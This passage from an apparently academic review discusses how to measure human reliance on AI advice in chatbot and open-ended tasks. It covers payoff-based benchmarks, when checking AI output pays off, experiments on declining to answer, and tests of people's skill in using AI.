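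| Participants' experience and background | Expected results for a different group of users |

Records of individual trials are the most valuable data for comparing studies, because other researchers can use them to recalculate almost any measure. *Beyond AI advice* could put ten datasets on one scale only because it had data on individual decisions. A percentage in a published table may be impossible to convert into another study's measure.

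Researchers who can't release such records, for instance because they contain patients' scans, could instead publish counts for each type of case. The counts would show how often each combination of right and wrong occurred across the initial judgement, the recommendation and the final decision. With two types of image and eight combinations, that comes to 16 numbers. Readers could use them to recalculate every figure in this section's first table and to reweight the results to another mix of clear and blurred images, but not to calculate averages for each person or to test whether the result holds for new images.

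## Do the measures work for chatbots and open-ended tasks?

Most of the experiments described so far give people one recommendation about each case, which they can accept or reject. Someone using a chatbot first decides whether to ask it anything, and often has no opinion of their own before asking. They may then question it over several turns, keep part of its answer and rewrite the rest, or give up on the question.

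Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement and switch rates fail as measures of reliance for chatbots and open-ended tasks. A chatbot may give arguments for two options and recommend neither. A person may also accept a chatbot's argument but reject its conclusion, which makes it unclear whether they relied on the chatbot.

### What carries over

The decision-theoretic definition requires a payoff for each outcome, a description of the information the person had, and a list of the actions they could have taken. None of these depends on the form of the advice. But the two recommenders and the disagreement case come from the standard experiment and don't fit a conversation.

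| Part of the definition | One recommendation per case | Chatbot or open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Score of the final decision | Score of the finished work, minus the cost of asking and checking |
| Information | The case, the initial judgement and the recommendation | Also what the person could learn by asking or checking |
| Alternatives | Submit the human's answer or the AI's | Ask or work alone, then accept, edit, check or decline to answer |
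| Two recommenders | The human's answer and the AI's answer | Two ways of working: without the AI, and sending its reply unchanged |
| Disagreement case | Initial judgement and recommendation differ | No direct equivalent |

Researchers can still estimate a rational baseline without collecting initial judgements. They can use either the average payoff of people randomly assigned to work without the chatbot or the payoff of the chatbot's unedited replies, whichever is higher.

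The rational benchmark is harder to estimate. Amin and colleagues, and later Guo and colleagues, define the value of information by the best payoff someone could achieve with it. In principle, this definition covers a page of text as well as a yes-or-no answer. But almost no two conversations are alike, so an estimate that treats each one as a separate signal will overfit. Researchers must also decide what an ideal reader could have inferred from the text.

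*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to written advice. As in the earlier work on charts, the loss is the best expected payoff possible with the information minus what people earn.

They also ran an experiment with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Participants corrected 36.4% of their wrong answers when the AI was right (their RAIR), and kept 89.7% of their right answers when the AI was wrong (their RSR).

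The text also influenced people in ways that these two ratios don't measure. When the person's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, the person switched to the right answer 17.4% of the time. When both were right, the person switched to a wrong answer 5.6% of the time. One participant gave up a right answer because a phrase in the analysis made another option seem plausible.

Cheng and colleagues did not calculate the payoff loss for these participants, but they prompted a language model to play an ideal reader and one with common human biases. When eight AI models presented the same facts in their own words, the ideal reader's accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points below the biased reader's to 6.1 points above it. The biased reader was right at least 71% of the time with every model, far more often than the real participants, so the simulation may be a poor guide to how much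 payoff people lose.

### Choosing whether to ask

On every task, people can choose to ask the chatbot or work alone, so researchers could apply reliance loss and discrimination loss to that choice. They could do this roughly with data from *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which gave people short tasks in easier and harder versions, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. People who could choose whether to use a chatbot used it on 38% of the easier tasks and 57% of the harder ones.

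In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without the chatbot. The chatbot added an average of 10 seconds per task on the easier tasks but saved an average of 7.5 seconds per task overall, which implies that it saved about 25 seconds per task on the harder ones. The table applies these averages to 100 tasks of each kind and considers only the time taken.

| | Easier tasks with chatbot | Harder tasks with chatbot | Seconds saved |
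|---|---|---|---|
| Always asking | 100 | 100 | 1,500 |
| People's choices | 38 | 57 | 1,045 |
| Best use of the same number of requests | 0 | 95 | 2,375 |
| Best policy | 0 | 100 | 2,500 |

People fell 1,455 seconds short of the best policy. Of that shortfall, 125 seconds came from asking too rarely and 1,330 came from asking on the wrong tasks. The figures are uncertain because they combine two experiments, and the average saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant.

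Time may also be the wrong payoff to measure, because the chatbot lowered people's average rating of their effort from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale. Someone who dislikes effort might sensibly use it even when it is slower. But people misjudged the time too, predicting an average saving of 55.7 seconds.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each of the 577 participants saw ten of the tool's attempts, then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each successful diagram. A random price determined whether a bid was accepted, so participants did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them.

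| Failures people saw | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 30% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

The last column assumes that people cared only about their average winnings. If so, their expectations fell by just 12 points when the failure rate rose by 40. The low bids don't prove that people undervalued the tool, because they had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to. Dislike of risk would also lower the bids. Still, this method measures reliance in money without an initial judgement.

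### When is it worth checking?

Someone who has a chatbot's answer can use it straight away or check it first. If a check reveals every error and lets the person correct it, checking is worthwhile when:

chance the answer is wrong × loss from using a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot's answers to travel questions have a 5% chance of being wrong, and checking one on an official website takes five minutes. If relying on a wrong museum opening time wastes 40 minutes, the expected loss from not checking is 5% of 40, or two minutes, so it is better to accept the answer unchecked. If relying on a wrong visa rule means missing a flight and wasting 600 minutes, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so it is better to check.

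A person who asks a chatbot for 100 opening times and never checks the answers can expect to lose 200 minutes to five wrong answers but save 500 minutes of checking. Outcome grading would count the five errors as over-reliance and leave out the time saved.

Real checks miss some errors and reject some right answers. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates this with an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It caught only seven of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. If carrying out an invalid plan is as bad as losing a valid one, the 100 checks prevent seven losses and cause one, for a net gain of six. Each check is therefore worth making only if it costs less than 6% of the loss from one bad plan. The limit would be 45% for a perfect checker, which would catch all 45 invalid plans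 and reject no valid ones. Samani and Atkeson treat whether to ask an AI, how much weight to give its answer and whether to check it as separate decisions.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports interview and survey responses in which 38% of participants said they always checked a language model's output, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant said they were more likely to check when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed illogical.

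How often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of how often they check its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tracked people's link clicks and web searches while testing several ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. One display produced higher agreement, but a different one was associated with less checking.

The time spent checking can also change which form of help looks best. In the fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, people worked faster with selected paragraphs or an AI's explanation than with only the full article, and their overall accuracy was similar. That favours the shorter aids if time matters. But people with explanations accepted more wrong facts, so explanations could still be the worst option if missed errors do enough harm.

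*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) includes these costs in its scoring. In its simulated settings, a decision-maker can delegate a task, check the result, ask for help or take over, and the paper scores each choice by expected cost. The decision-makers are language models that are given all the rules and costs, information that people using a chatbot rarely have.

### Declining to answer

A person can also say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

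In the first two experiments, some participants could ask the AI for advice. People declined to answer 36% of questions without the AI and 6% with it in one experiment, and 44% and 3% in the other. The last three experiments also varied whether people were paid for accuracy. Among those who were not, 27.5% of answers were right without the AI and 9.2% with it. One of these three experiments measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

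Participants with a financial incentive gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The researchers don't report average earnings, but the other figures are enough to calculate them.

| Experiment, paid groups | Declined: without AI / with AI | Right: without AI / with AI | Average earnings over six questions: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
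| Optional advice with confidence ratings | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% | −7 cents / −38 cents |
| Optional advice with repeated reminders of the payments | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% | −3 cents / −36 cents |
| Advice shown automatically | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% | −4 cents / −39 cents |

Both groups would have done better by declining every question, but people with the AI lost over 30 cents more. Payment helped them somewhat, raising their accuracy by five to eight percentage points and reducing how often they asked for advice when it was optional. None of the three experiments supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining.

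Accuracy alone can't show whether declining was wise, because it scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and declining earns nothing. A person should answer only if:

chance of being right > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 50% with a one-point penalty, as in the paid groups, and 80% with a four-point penalty. With no penalty, a guess can't do worse than declining, so the unpaid participants lost nothing by answering more questions. When declining is an option, the ideal decision-maker has to compare the expected payoffs of the human's answer, the AI's answer and declining for each case.

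Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to answer. But misplaced confidence could explain the result without any change in threshold. In the paid group that gave confidence ratings, the average with the AI was 73.5, and someone who really had a 73.5% chance of being right should have answered.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) applies similar penalties to language models. As the penalty rose, the models scored further below what they could have achieved by acting on their own stated confidence. Acting on their confidence would not have helped people in the film experiments, because it was badly wrong.

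### Why advice that is always wrong is a special case

Marcoccia and colleagues designed their study to rule out the possibility that people stopped declining because they were sensibly relying on a good tool, and the design does this well. Random assignment also shows that the AI caused people to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

But the experiments can't show how much people should rely on AI in ordinary use, because almost all the advice was wrong. Of the 18 recorded answers, the researchers accepted only one as correct, a description of a cartoon turtle as green. If advice is always wrong, people shouldn't rely on it at all, and anything that makes them distrust the AI looks like an improvement. Researchers also can't measure under-reliance, RAIR or how well people tell right advice from wrong, because there is no right advice to reject.

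Participants could not have known that the researchers had selected questions the AI got wrong. Under the same payment rule, someone who always followed a 90%-accurate AI would gain eight cents per question on average, while someone who always declined would gain nothing. Always following earns more than always declining whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would decline as rarely if the AI were usually right.

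To study the appropriate level of reliance, researchers would need to include right and wrong advice in realistic proportions, and some questions that people would do best to decline to answer.

### Measuring a whole conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues propose several measures for chatbots. The table describes the main ones and what each leaves out.

| Proposed measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
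|---|---|---|
| Influence at each turn | How much a person adopts as the conversation develops | Whether adopting it helped |
| Edit distance and similarity of meaning | How much the text changes between a person's draft and the final version | Whether the changes were improvements |
| Goal completion, with later follow-up | Whether the person achieved what they wanted | What they would have achieved without the AI |
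| Reliance compared with correctness | Whether people rely more on right outputs than on wrong ones | How much each mistake costs |
| Tracking of checks | Source clicks and follow-up questions | Whether a check was worth the time |

Ibrahim and colleagues propose these measures but don't test whether they work. Measures of adopted text have the same weakness as the agreement rate, because copying a correct paragraph scores the same as copying a wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that relying heavily on AI while rarely checking its answers may signal over-reliance, but it could also be a sensible way to save time on answers that are usually right and matter little.

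Other conversations have no right answer. In the donation experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the chatbots gave more facts and reasons than human advisers, but donations were about the same. Researchers can measure how advice affects donations, but they can't calculate a payoff loss without first deciding how much a person ought to give.

### Testing people on real work

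Peh and colleagues propose testing how well people use AI by giving them samples of real work. Candidates can use a live AI, and examiners mark the finished work the same way whether the candidate or the AI drafted it. Candidates then answer questions about what they submitted, without access to the AI. This separates people who understand their work from those who only pass on the AI's output. Some tasks also test whether candidates can correct errors in an AI's draft without changing what was already correct.

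The main difficulty is that the AI may be able to do a task alone. Peh and colleagues define a task's *AI floor* as the pass rate of the best strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill being tested, such as pasting in the task and sending back the reply. They assume that anyone who can't do the human part of the task falls back on this strategy:

chance of passing = AI floor + (1 − AI floor) × chance of being able to do the human part

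If the floor is 50%, someone with a 40% chance of being able to do the human part will pass 70% of the time. The AI accounts for 30 of those 70 percentage points. Peh and colleagues calculate that a test made up of such tasks needs three times as many tasks as a test with no floor to measure people equally precisely.

Developers can estimate the floor before testing anyone by running the low-effort strategies themselves, but a reliable estimate takes many runs. If the AI fails in five out of five runs, the floor could still be as high as 45%. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 failures in a row.

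The evidence so far comes almost entirely from simulations with one AI model. In about 700 runs, the model handled many features meant to make tasks harder, such as conflicting figures and errors planted in a draft. In ten of 16 questions, the work required initially seemed to stop simple copying from succeeding, but only three questions stopped the strongest low-effort strategies in every condition. In a later test of the grading rules, one of 155 copied answers reached the passing standard. The developers had revised the questions against the same model until the questions passed, so these results are probably optimistic. The results also don't show whether the scores predict how well people work with AI in their jobs.

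The test is also scored differently from a payoff measure. It records time but leaves it out of the score, because scoring time would favour people who send the AI's work without reading it. Candidates who don't use the AI fail, even if their work is good, because the test is meant to measure skill in using it. An employer who cared only about the value of the work and the time it took might prefer someone who knew when not to use the AI.
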